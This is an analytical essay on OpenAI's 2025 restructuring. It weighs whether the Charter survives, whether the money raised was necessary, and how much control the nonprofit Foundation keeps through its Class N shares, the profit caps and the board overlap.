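Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment that the nonprofit's current mission would stay in place after the transaction (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI's defenders are therefore right that the restructuring left the mission unchanged, but it did not make it permanent. The duty to notify California's attorney general of changes to the company's mission gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. The list of changes requiring notice does not include amendments to the nonprofit's own certificate.

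A tax return has less force than the certificate. Willison points out that the return's mission statement carries some legal weight, because the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. An officer also signs the return under penalty of perjury. But the form asks only for a brief description, and changing that description does not amend the certificate. The returns are best read as evidence of how officers chose to describe OpenAI's purpose each year. A blog post has even less force and creates no duty to the charity's beneficiaries, though a court may treat it as evidence of what the leaders intended or led others to believe.

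### Did the 2026 principles replace the Charter?

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission and named five principles to guide OpenAI's work:

- **Democratization:** OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone.
- **Empowerment:** Users should have wide freedom, within limits that OpenAI will relax as evidence accumulates.
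- **Universal prosperity:** Everyone should have easy access to AI with plenty of compute behind it. Altman gives this as the reason for buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small.
- **Resilience:** Companies, governments and society must prepare together for new risks, such as AI that makes it easier to create a pathogen.
- **Adaptability:** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will be open about when, how and why its principles change.

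Some commentators thought the post's five principles replaced the Charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, for example, counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new text, and concluded that OpenAI had stopped seeing itself as a laboratory racing towards a single capability. The count is correct, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. One of the two mentions is in the mission itself, and Altman also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". Six weeks later, he and Pachocki used "AGI" six times in their plan.

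Altman's post does not mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He could not have withdrawn it alone, because OpenAI promised in the California agreement that the company would publish it. The agreement describes the Charter as the principles "the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation). The Delaware condition also binds the company, directly requiring it to use those principles.

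The Charter has this protection because of the negotiations with the attorneys general. In a November comparison of OpenAI's successive structures, Not For Private Gain found that the stop-and-assist commitment would have lapsed by default under the plan to end nonprofit control. The commitment survived under the final structure, along with the rest of the Charter.

The Charter could still lose influence while remaining in force. Altman's five principles omit several of its promises, including the duty to humanity, the pledge to minimise conflicts of interest and the stop-and-assist commitment. The closest he comes to stop-and-assist is saying that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not explain how the old and new principles fit together, although he promises to be open about changes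 of principle. If they conflict, employees may well follow the newer ones.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to notify the state before changing the company's mission, but not before changing the Charter. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI agreed to the Charter as it stood in October 2025. OpenAI could reply that it agreed to publish its principles, and that principles may develop. No court has heard either argument.

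### From ensuring to building

The Charter describes building AGI as one way to achieve the mission, and helping someone else build it well as another. In later documents, building AGI often reads like the mission itself.

OpenAI amended its certificate in 2020, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year described the nonprofit's mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". Its returns for 2021 to 2023 described the mission as building general-purpose AI. A web page explaining the capped-profit structure also described it as building AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. The 2023 Aestas agreement described the mission as ensuring that safe AGI "is developed", without specifying who would develop it.

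Whether OpenAI's mission is to build AGI or to ensure that AGI benefits humanity affects which decisions count as success. Under the second version, OpenAI might succeed by slowing down, sharing what it knows about safety or helping a rival. But if the mission is to build AGI, OpenAI fails whenever it falls behind, and raising more money to keep up serves the mission almost by definition. Treating building AGI as the mission would be a case of what Merton called displacement of goals, in which a means becomes an end.

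The written record does not show a steady shift in that direction. Since 2020, OpenAI's legal purpose has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, regardless of what its officers wrote on tax returns. The much-criticised 2024 return changed "build" back to "ensure". Not For Private Gain insists that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, and critics who agree should count that change as an improvement.

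In the June 2026 plan, by contrast, Altman and Pachocki give OpenAI three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and argue that making AI safe will require help from such systems.

Altman and Pachocki's goal of a personal AGI for everyone comes close to equating humanity's benefit with having a product OpenAI sells. They call for an international body that could slow development, but they do not repeat the Charter's statement that OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping others build safe and beneficial AGI. Their plan's focus on building does not prove that the mission has shrunk, since a company's plan naturally covers what the company itself will do.

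## Did building advanced AI require the money OpenAI raised?

OpenAI needed more money than its donors were giving. Musk told the other founders so in 2018, and the *Not for Private Gain* group accepts that OpenAI may raise capital through a for-profit arm. The disagreement is about how much more it needed, and what it had to promise investors to get it. OpenAI's claim of necessity rests on four premises:

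1. Building AGI takes as much compute as the largest developers use.
2. The cost of that compute outgrows what charitable donors can give.
3. Investors will supply the rest only if they can expect ordinary returns.
4. Only a laboratory at the frontier can influence how AGI turns out.

The evidence about cost is strong. The evidence about investors' terms is mixed, and the claim about influence is mostly a judgement.

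### What donors pledged and what they gave

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk wrote to them in 2015 that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI later gave the total as $137 million in cash, about 14% of the $1 billion announced. Google and Microsoft each added $50 million or more in computing credits and discounts.

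Much of this shortfall came from a quarrel, so it does not show that donors had reached their limit. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, while he and the other founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit company. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that the suspension left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running coverage. In 2018 OpenAI sought $100 million in donations and raised just under $50 million. The main donors included foundations set up by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

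Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Donations could keep a research laboratory open, but the founders doubted whether donations could keep it competitive with Google.

### The founders' change of mind

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that progress depended mainly on ideas from top researchers and less on large computing clusters. By June 2017, when OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, he reported that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

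OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever's immediate request was for 5,000 graphics processors in place of 600, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and up to $6 million to run for a year. Donors could pay for that, so in 2017 the case for bringing in investors rested on a forecast that costs would grow.

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that in early talks with possible backers he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In the same email he argued that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. That December, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

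Neither side is neutral. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and Musk had wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which gave him a reason to call the nonprofit hopeless. But the emails were written years before the lawsuit, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes a court filing in which Musk accepts that the founders worried in 2017 that AGI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise from donations. OpenAI therefore did not invent the concern later to excuse its restructuring.

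OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Anyone who expected even half that rate to continue had good reason in 2019 to think that donations would not keep up with the cost of compute.

### How soon a donor's budget runs out

Costs have since grown more slowly than that, but still very fast. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training costs are now growing 3.5-fold a year. Training compute is growing faster, at fivefold a year, but each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance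 every year.

These rates let us calculate how long a fixed annual budget would cover training. If training costs C dollars a year now and that cost grows by a factor of g each year, it passes a budget of B dollars a year after ln(B/C) ÷ ln(g) years. As a starting cost, we can use the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026).

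| Donors' fixed annual budget | Years after 2024 until final training runs cost more, at 3.5× a year | The same, at 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $10 billion | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| $100 billion | 4.2 | 6.1 |

At the current rate, a tenfold increase in donations buys about 22 more months. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's total compute spending on research and development in 2024 at about $5 billion, most of it on experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released, rather than on final training runs. All the cash that donors ever gave OpenAI would have paid for about 100 days of that year's final training runs, or 10 days of its research compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the donations would cover one day of that.

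So donations could not have kept OpenAI at the frontier unless they too had more than tripled every year. But Epoch AI's growth rate measures what leading developers choose to spend. It is the price of keeping up with them, and nobody knows the price of AGI. OpenAI's own figures have moved a long way:

| Date | Figure | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $100 million, then $1 billion | Altman and Brockman's planned fundraising, then the public announcement |
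| 2017 | Under $10 billion | Hardware to build AGI |
| 2019 | About $10 billion | Total to raise in order to build AGI |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 figures include the cost of serving a billion users. Even allowing for that, the 2019 estimate was badly wrong. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) said it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. It argued that the hundreds of billions of dollars major companies were investing in AI showed "what it will really take".

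Looking at other developers' budgets is a sensible way to estimate the cost of competing, but it is a seriously flawed guide to what the mission requires, because those developers were also watching OpenAI. If each developer sets its budget by the others' budgets, the amount it "needs" has no ceiling. OpenAI's leaders never named a sum beyond which they would look for another way to serve the mission, so the necessity argument does badly on the test of setting limits in advance.

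### What OpenAI raises and spends now

OpenAI told prospective investors in a document in early 2026 that it had about $665 billion in estimated compute commitments through 2030, CNBC reported. It had just announced $110 billion in funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. By comparison, Microsoft, its main backer since 2019, had invested $13 billion in total.

The $856 billion in the table comes from a July presentation. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) compares this figure with February's target and cautions that part of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the July figure covers infrastructure as well as compute. In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May.

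OpenAI can plan to spend so much more than it burns because it expects revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030, and because partners finance much of the construction. It owns very little of the hardware it uses. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion up front. Cloud companies paid most of these costs and rented the capacity to OpenAI, so OpenAI needed both cash and enough credibility with them to sign long contracts.

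The latest figures are worse than the July plan implied. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue forecasts also warrant caution. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

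### How much of the money goes to customers?

Much of OpenAI's compute runs ChatGPT and other products instead of developing better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after a larger share went to research in 2024. Epoch AI put the cost of serving users in 2024 at about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $3.7 billion in revenue.

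Customers pay for much of the compute they use, so critics would be too quick to conclude that half of OpenAI's compute bill has nothing to do with building AGI. It is more useful to compare the company's revenue with its costs. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports, from audited figures obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing.

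Subtracting research spending leaves about $15 billion in other costs, roughly $2 billion more than revenue. The calculation is crude because a pure research laboratory would also have some of those costs, and some of the research improved products. Still, it suggests that in 2025 the commercial business roughly paid for itself and contributed little or nothing to research, which investors funded.

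OpenAI replies that its business should not be judged on a single year. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Friar, defended a cycle in which research, products, revenue and compute feed one another. She cited an 80% price cut for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a 20% cut in the cost of serving OpenAI's models, which came from a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the serving software.

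Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that a single investment in research supports many products. She also wrote that OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. If so, the systems OpenAI sells are also speeding up its research, and it makes little sense to treat products and research as competing for the same chips.

Friar's argument is plausible, and OpenAI's revenue has grown about as fast as any company's ever has. But OpenAI still needs investors, because its cash burn in 2026 exceeds its expected revenue of $35 billion. So far, commercial success has helped mostly by attracting more investment. Her argument also supports having products and customers, but it does not explain why the profit caps had to go, since ChatGPT became a mass product while they were in force.

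### Could OpenAI have spent less?

Anthropic, a rival at the frontier, projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI, which implies spending of about $9.7 billion. OpenAI's spending was more than three times as high, although the two companies may not count costs in the same way. Landymore attributes part of the difference in their finances to strategy, because Anthropic concentrated on business customers while OpenAI built a broad consumer service that has proved less cost-effective.

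Anthropic also relied on investors, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its experience suggests that OpenAI could have stayed near the frontier with smaller losses, but not that donations could have covered the cost.

Some Chinese developers have worked on budgets much closer to what donors could fund. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, almost exactly the total OpenAI has received in cash donations. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu took both figures from the companies' share-sale documents. Both companies publish the weights of most of their models, and in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and cyber-defence ability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it was six or seven months behind the best closed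 models.

A capable model therefore costs far less to build than OpenAI spends, provided that another company has already developed one. Followers can read published research, learn which approaches work and train on the output of stronger models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for such training. Denain and Wu expected followers to need less experimentation and so devote a larger share of their research compute to final training. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive because they had only three companies to compare.

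Progress also depends on ideas. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that several key ideas were still missing, but he also compared computers to a particle accelerator, without which even the cleverest physicists would be stuck. Friar gave a recent example in which OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% by improving how it retained its reasoning and managed its context. This required no change to the model and used a sixth as much output. Such gains get more from each unit of compute, but they help rich laboratories as much as poor ones, so having more compute remains an advantage.

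Whether OpenAI could have chosen to trail the leading developers depends on what it needed a model for. Being six months behind would be a serious problem for a lab that wanted to decide how the first AGI behaves, but it would hardly affect one that studied the risks of AI, tested other developers' systems or gave poor countries free access to a good model.

### Did investors need uncapped returns?

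OpenAI's need for capital in 2019 justified taking investors' money. The company raised it through a structure that capped investors' returns, and under that structure Microsoft invested more than the $10 billion OpenAI had expected in 2019 that AGI would cost. The need for capital therefore does not by itself explain why OpenAI removed the caps in 2025.

In a December 2024 post, OpenAI explained why it wanted to change its structure. It said investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it now required, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The post did not estimate how much less investors would provide if their returns were capped, or say whether they would have accepted higher caps. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had never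 adequately explained how safeguards Altman defended to Congress in 2023 became obstacles a year later.

The terms of OpenAI's fundraising are better evidence than the post. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and agreed to a $40 billion round in 2025, both before it removed the profit caps. But Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reported that the $6.6 billion would become debt unless OpenAI converted, and that $20 billion of the larger round depended on conversion by the end of 2025. Investors clearly cared about these terms, but they might still have invested without them, since a buyer with bargaining power asks for more than the minimum.

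OpenAI's December 2024 plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, and *Obsolete* reported that investors had begun pressing for a change of status after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, but early in 2026 it still announced the $110 billion round, with the nonprofit appointing its directors. So investors accepted at least one unusual feature that OpenAI had proposed to remove for their sake. The round did not test whether they would also have accepted the caps, which were already gone. The caps may have been a real obstacle to raising money at this scale, but OpenAI has shown only that investors disliked them.

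Selling shares to the public seems even less necessary. By June, OpenAI had reached a valuation of $852 billion as a private company, according to CBS News, and it said at the time that some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion three months before Anthropic went public, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

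The case for a listing has strengthened since then. Investors in OpenAI's current round are frustrated by how little it discloses about its finances, according to Landymore, and a listed company must publish its accounts. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic's listing raised at least $81 billion, four times what OpenAI is struggling to raise privately. To carry out its $856 billion plan, OpenAI will probably have to sell shares to the public eventually. But it chose the size of that plan, and much of the pressure to list comes from commitments it has already made.

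### Does OpenAI have to be the builder?

The first three premises, which concern the cost of being at the frontier, matter to the mission only if OpenAI has to be there. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI, so whether it has to be at the frontier depends on a judgement about influence. Altman made that judgement before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released by the court and the company.

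There are good reasons to believe this. A developer decides what its systems will refuse to do, who may use them and when to release them, while an outside critic can only ask the developer to choose differently. OpenAI also says that selling products taught it how much safety in the real world differs from what it had expected in the lab. A lab with obsolete models may also struggle to recruit people who understand the newest ones.

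But Brockman described other kinds of influence in his January 2018 email. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and thought that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit, putting more effort into safety and giving governments advice they could trust. Six months earlier, he had sketched a path that ended in a government project. OpenAI would still have needed compute under either idea, but both treated its independence from investors, or its willingness to hand over the work, as a source of influence. By taking commercial capital, OpenAI gained one kind of influence and lost some of the other, and anyone who counts only the gain will always favour raising more.

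The premise has also weakened since 2015, when Altman could reasonably fear that Google would be alone at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 five developers were each using computing power equal to more than 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind was too small to be certain. If OpenAI fell back now, Google would still have competitors at the frontier. OpenAI's place there is worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the mission only if OpenAI would use it better than the other four developers would.

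## What did the nonprofit give up, and does it still control the company?

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the right to manage the business, its authority over AGI, and its claim to all profit above the investors' caps. It received 26% of the new company and kept the power to choose the company's directors and to stop the release of a model. Those powers still give it legal control, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so in most matters they would be supervising themselves.

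### From running the business to choosing its board

OpenAI created its capped-profit business in 2019 as a limited partnership and later ran it through a limited liability company. The owners of either kind of business can set most of its rules by contract. OpenAI's contracts put the nonprofit's board in charge of the business and ranked the mission above profit. OpenAI said in 2019 that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected lower multiples for later investors.

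In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compared the old structure, that proposal and the final result.

| | Capped-profit structure, 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
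|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first? | The mission's | At best, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Only the mission counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance |
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit's board manages the business | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit appoints all of them; it can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders |
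| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company, by default | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Who receives the profits? | Investors up to their caps, then the nonprofit | Shareholders; the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion | Shareholders in proportion; the nonprofit holds 26% and a warrant |
| What can attorneys general oversee? | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing the company does | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the restructuring agreements |

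The final structure is much closer to the old one than the proposal was, but the nonprofit did not recover its authority over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Not For Private Gain found that this exclusion was gone. Reaching AGI still has some contractual effect, since Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). But if the Foundation wanted to keep AGI off the market, it would now have to justify the decision as a matter of safety or security, or replace the company's directors. This may soon matter, because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

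The change in directors' duties affects more decisions. When the company sets prices, sells advertising or lobbies against a law, its directors may now weigh shareholders' returns against the mission. Obsolete reported in 2025 that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its stated benefit. Only shareholders can bring such a case. The Foundation is a large shareholder and has the best reason to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would have to sue themselves.

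### Why OpenAI reversed its plan in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its proposal. Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of California nonprofits were also pressing both offices to act.

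OpenAI had a financial reason to avoid a long legal fight, because tens of billions of dollars from its latest funding rounds depended on a restructuring. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reports that the revised plan still produced an ordinary company with no limit on investors' returns, so OpenAI could keep the money. The finance chief of SoftBank, which had led the most recent round, told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from the firm's perspective.

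Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a letter to Bonta, which Obsolete obtained. They said many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual governance. That is the most direct evidence OpenAI has offered that its old structure cost it money. However, OpenAI gave no names or amounts, and Bloomberg had reported that investors wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling. The lawyers also confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the company's directors, and conceded that those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the mission.

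Keeping the nonprofit in charge of appointments may also have suited OpenAI's management. In February 2025, three months before the reversal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Founders of listed companies often hold similar rights so that outside shareholders cannot remove them. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal to management, such rights mainly protect management from large investors such as Microsoft.

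The reversal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI itself valued nonprofit control, since it had proposed to end that control and restored it under legal pressure, at little apparent cost to its investors. It is better evidence that charity law is effective, because two state officials with no shares in OpenAI recovered powers that its board had been prepared to give up.

### What the attorneys general obtained

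Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the transaction. She and Bonta then agreed not to object to it in return for 20 commitments. Several of the most important concern Class N shares, a special class of stock that only the Foundation holds. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, these shares do two jobs:

- **Appointments:** The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
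- **Approvals:** The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights.

Class N shares separate control from ownership. The Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still appoint every director, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned prospective investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Issuing new shares shrinks the Foundation's stake but not this power. But the power lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. As with a change to the mission, California's attorney general would presumably get 21 days' notice of that decision but no veto.

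Other shareholders can resist only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This was a weak threat at the restructuring. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of the other votes would have had to favor it. Microsoft held roughly 27%, so nobody could remove a director if both Microsoft and the Foundation objected. If new share issues or sales cut the Foundation's stake to 10%, removal over its opposition would take about 74% of the other votes.

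Even if shareholders voted a director out, they could not pick the replacement, because the Foundation fills the seat. But a director who expects to be voted out for putting the mission first may hesitate to do so, and a public listing would bring in more shareholders with no reason to share that priority.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, like the company's directors, must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

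The mission-only rule is stronger than anything Delaware law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation, and where it applies, it keeps the old ranking of mission over profit. But the agreement weakens the rule by not defining "safety and security". Directors could reasonably treat the release of a model that helps people build weapons as a safety decision, but it is less clear whether the term covers a budget that leaves safety researchers short of computing power, or a lobbying campaign against a testing law. OpenAI promised to write the committee's approval rights into a contract between the Foundation and the company, and the committee's authority also rests on a September 2024 board resolution, but neither document is public.

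The company must also supply the Foundation with technology, research and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The California agreement further requires an independent majority on the company's board, yearly training for people who serve on both boards, regular meetings with the attorney general's office, and at least one public report a year on progress toward the mission.

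In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons' office welcomed an arrangement that left a nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the proposal but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission.

### What were the profit caps worth?

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for an ordinary share of everything. To compare the two, let V be the total value the company will ever have to divide among its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees could have claimed under the caps. Ignoring a small ordinary stake, which Reuters reported at about 2% in 2023, the nonprofit would receive:

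- under the old terms, V − C if V is larger than C, and otherwise nothing;
- under the new terms, 0.26 × V, before dilution and before any shares from its warrant.

The nonprofit gets the same amount under the old and new terms when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. It does better under the new terms below that value and under the old terms above it. OpenAI has not disclosed C, so the table uses two invented values.

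| Company's value (V) | Old terms if C is $0.5 trillion | Old terms if C is $2 trillion | New terms (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, the old terms would pay more than the new ones only if C were below $925 billion. But the old terms could be valuable even if C were higher, because the company may grow. Suppose C is $2 trillion and the company will end up worth either $1 trillion or $20 trillion. The old terms would pay nothing in the first case and $18 trillion in the second, while the new terms would pay $0.26 trillion or $5.2 trillion. On average, the old terms are worth more if the chance of the $20 trillion outcome is above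 about 2%.

The nonprofit made a good trade if one expects OpenAI to become a very successful but conventional technology company, but it gave up most of what mattered if one takes seriously the founders' prediction that AGI could capture an enormous share of the world's wealth. The profit caps existed for that second case, and OpenAI's leaders still say that AGI is close.

The warrant makes up part of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with the number increasing the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give a number. To match the old terms in the $20 trillion case, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 90%, which hardly seems possible when the company has sold most of its ordinary shares to others.

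OpenAI has a fair argument about timing. Taylor said that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for money that never came, whereas it can sell shares or borrow against them much sooner. If charitable spending can do most to reduce AGI's risks before AGI arrives, a smaller sum now may be worth more than a vast one later.

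New share sales would also dilute the Foundation's stake. If new shares made up a tenth of the company's enlarged total, the Foundation's 26% would become 23.4%. Fundraising would have cost the nonprofit something under the old terms too, because new investors would have added to C.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better, which could affect decisions about releasing models. The concern is reasonable, but the old terms created an even stronger incentive. The nonprofit was to receive almost nothing until investors reached their caps, and every additional dollar after that. Its directors could ignore that incentive because they had no duty to enrich the nonprofit at the mission's expense, and they still have no such duty.

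Outsiders cannot judge whether the Foundation received a fair price. Aguilar and Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the price was fair. That seems too strong, because Moelis advised the Delaware Department of Justice's lawyers, and fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of the review's three stated aims. OpenAI says independent advisers also assisted the nonprofit's board. But the Delaware announcement gives no valuation, and California's agreement relied on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

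Some critics thought the size of the nonprofit's stake was not the main issue. Before the deal, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had in effect been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. LAist reported that EyesOnOpenAI wanted OpenAI to transfer the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit, and cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. The transfer would have given the public a charity with no ties to the company, but it would probably also have ended the charity's influence over how OpenAI builds AGI, unless the new nonprofit had taken over the Class N powers.

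### Could the Foundation overrule the company?

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also served on the company's board. OpenAI says it chose this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This reasoning has some merit. Directors who know the business are harder to mislead, and a charity's board that met the company's managers only occasionally might never learn which decisions to question.

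The overlap also removes the independent judgement that the Class N shares were meant to protect. A person who approves a product launch as a company director is unlikely to replace himself for it when acting as a nonprofit director. The annual training on dual duties may help directors recognise the conflict, but it does not change their interests.

The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He has the expertise that critics had asked for, and he owes a duty only to the nonprofit.

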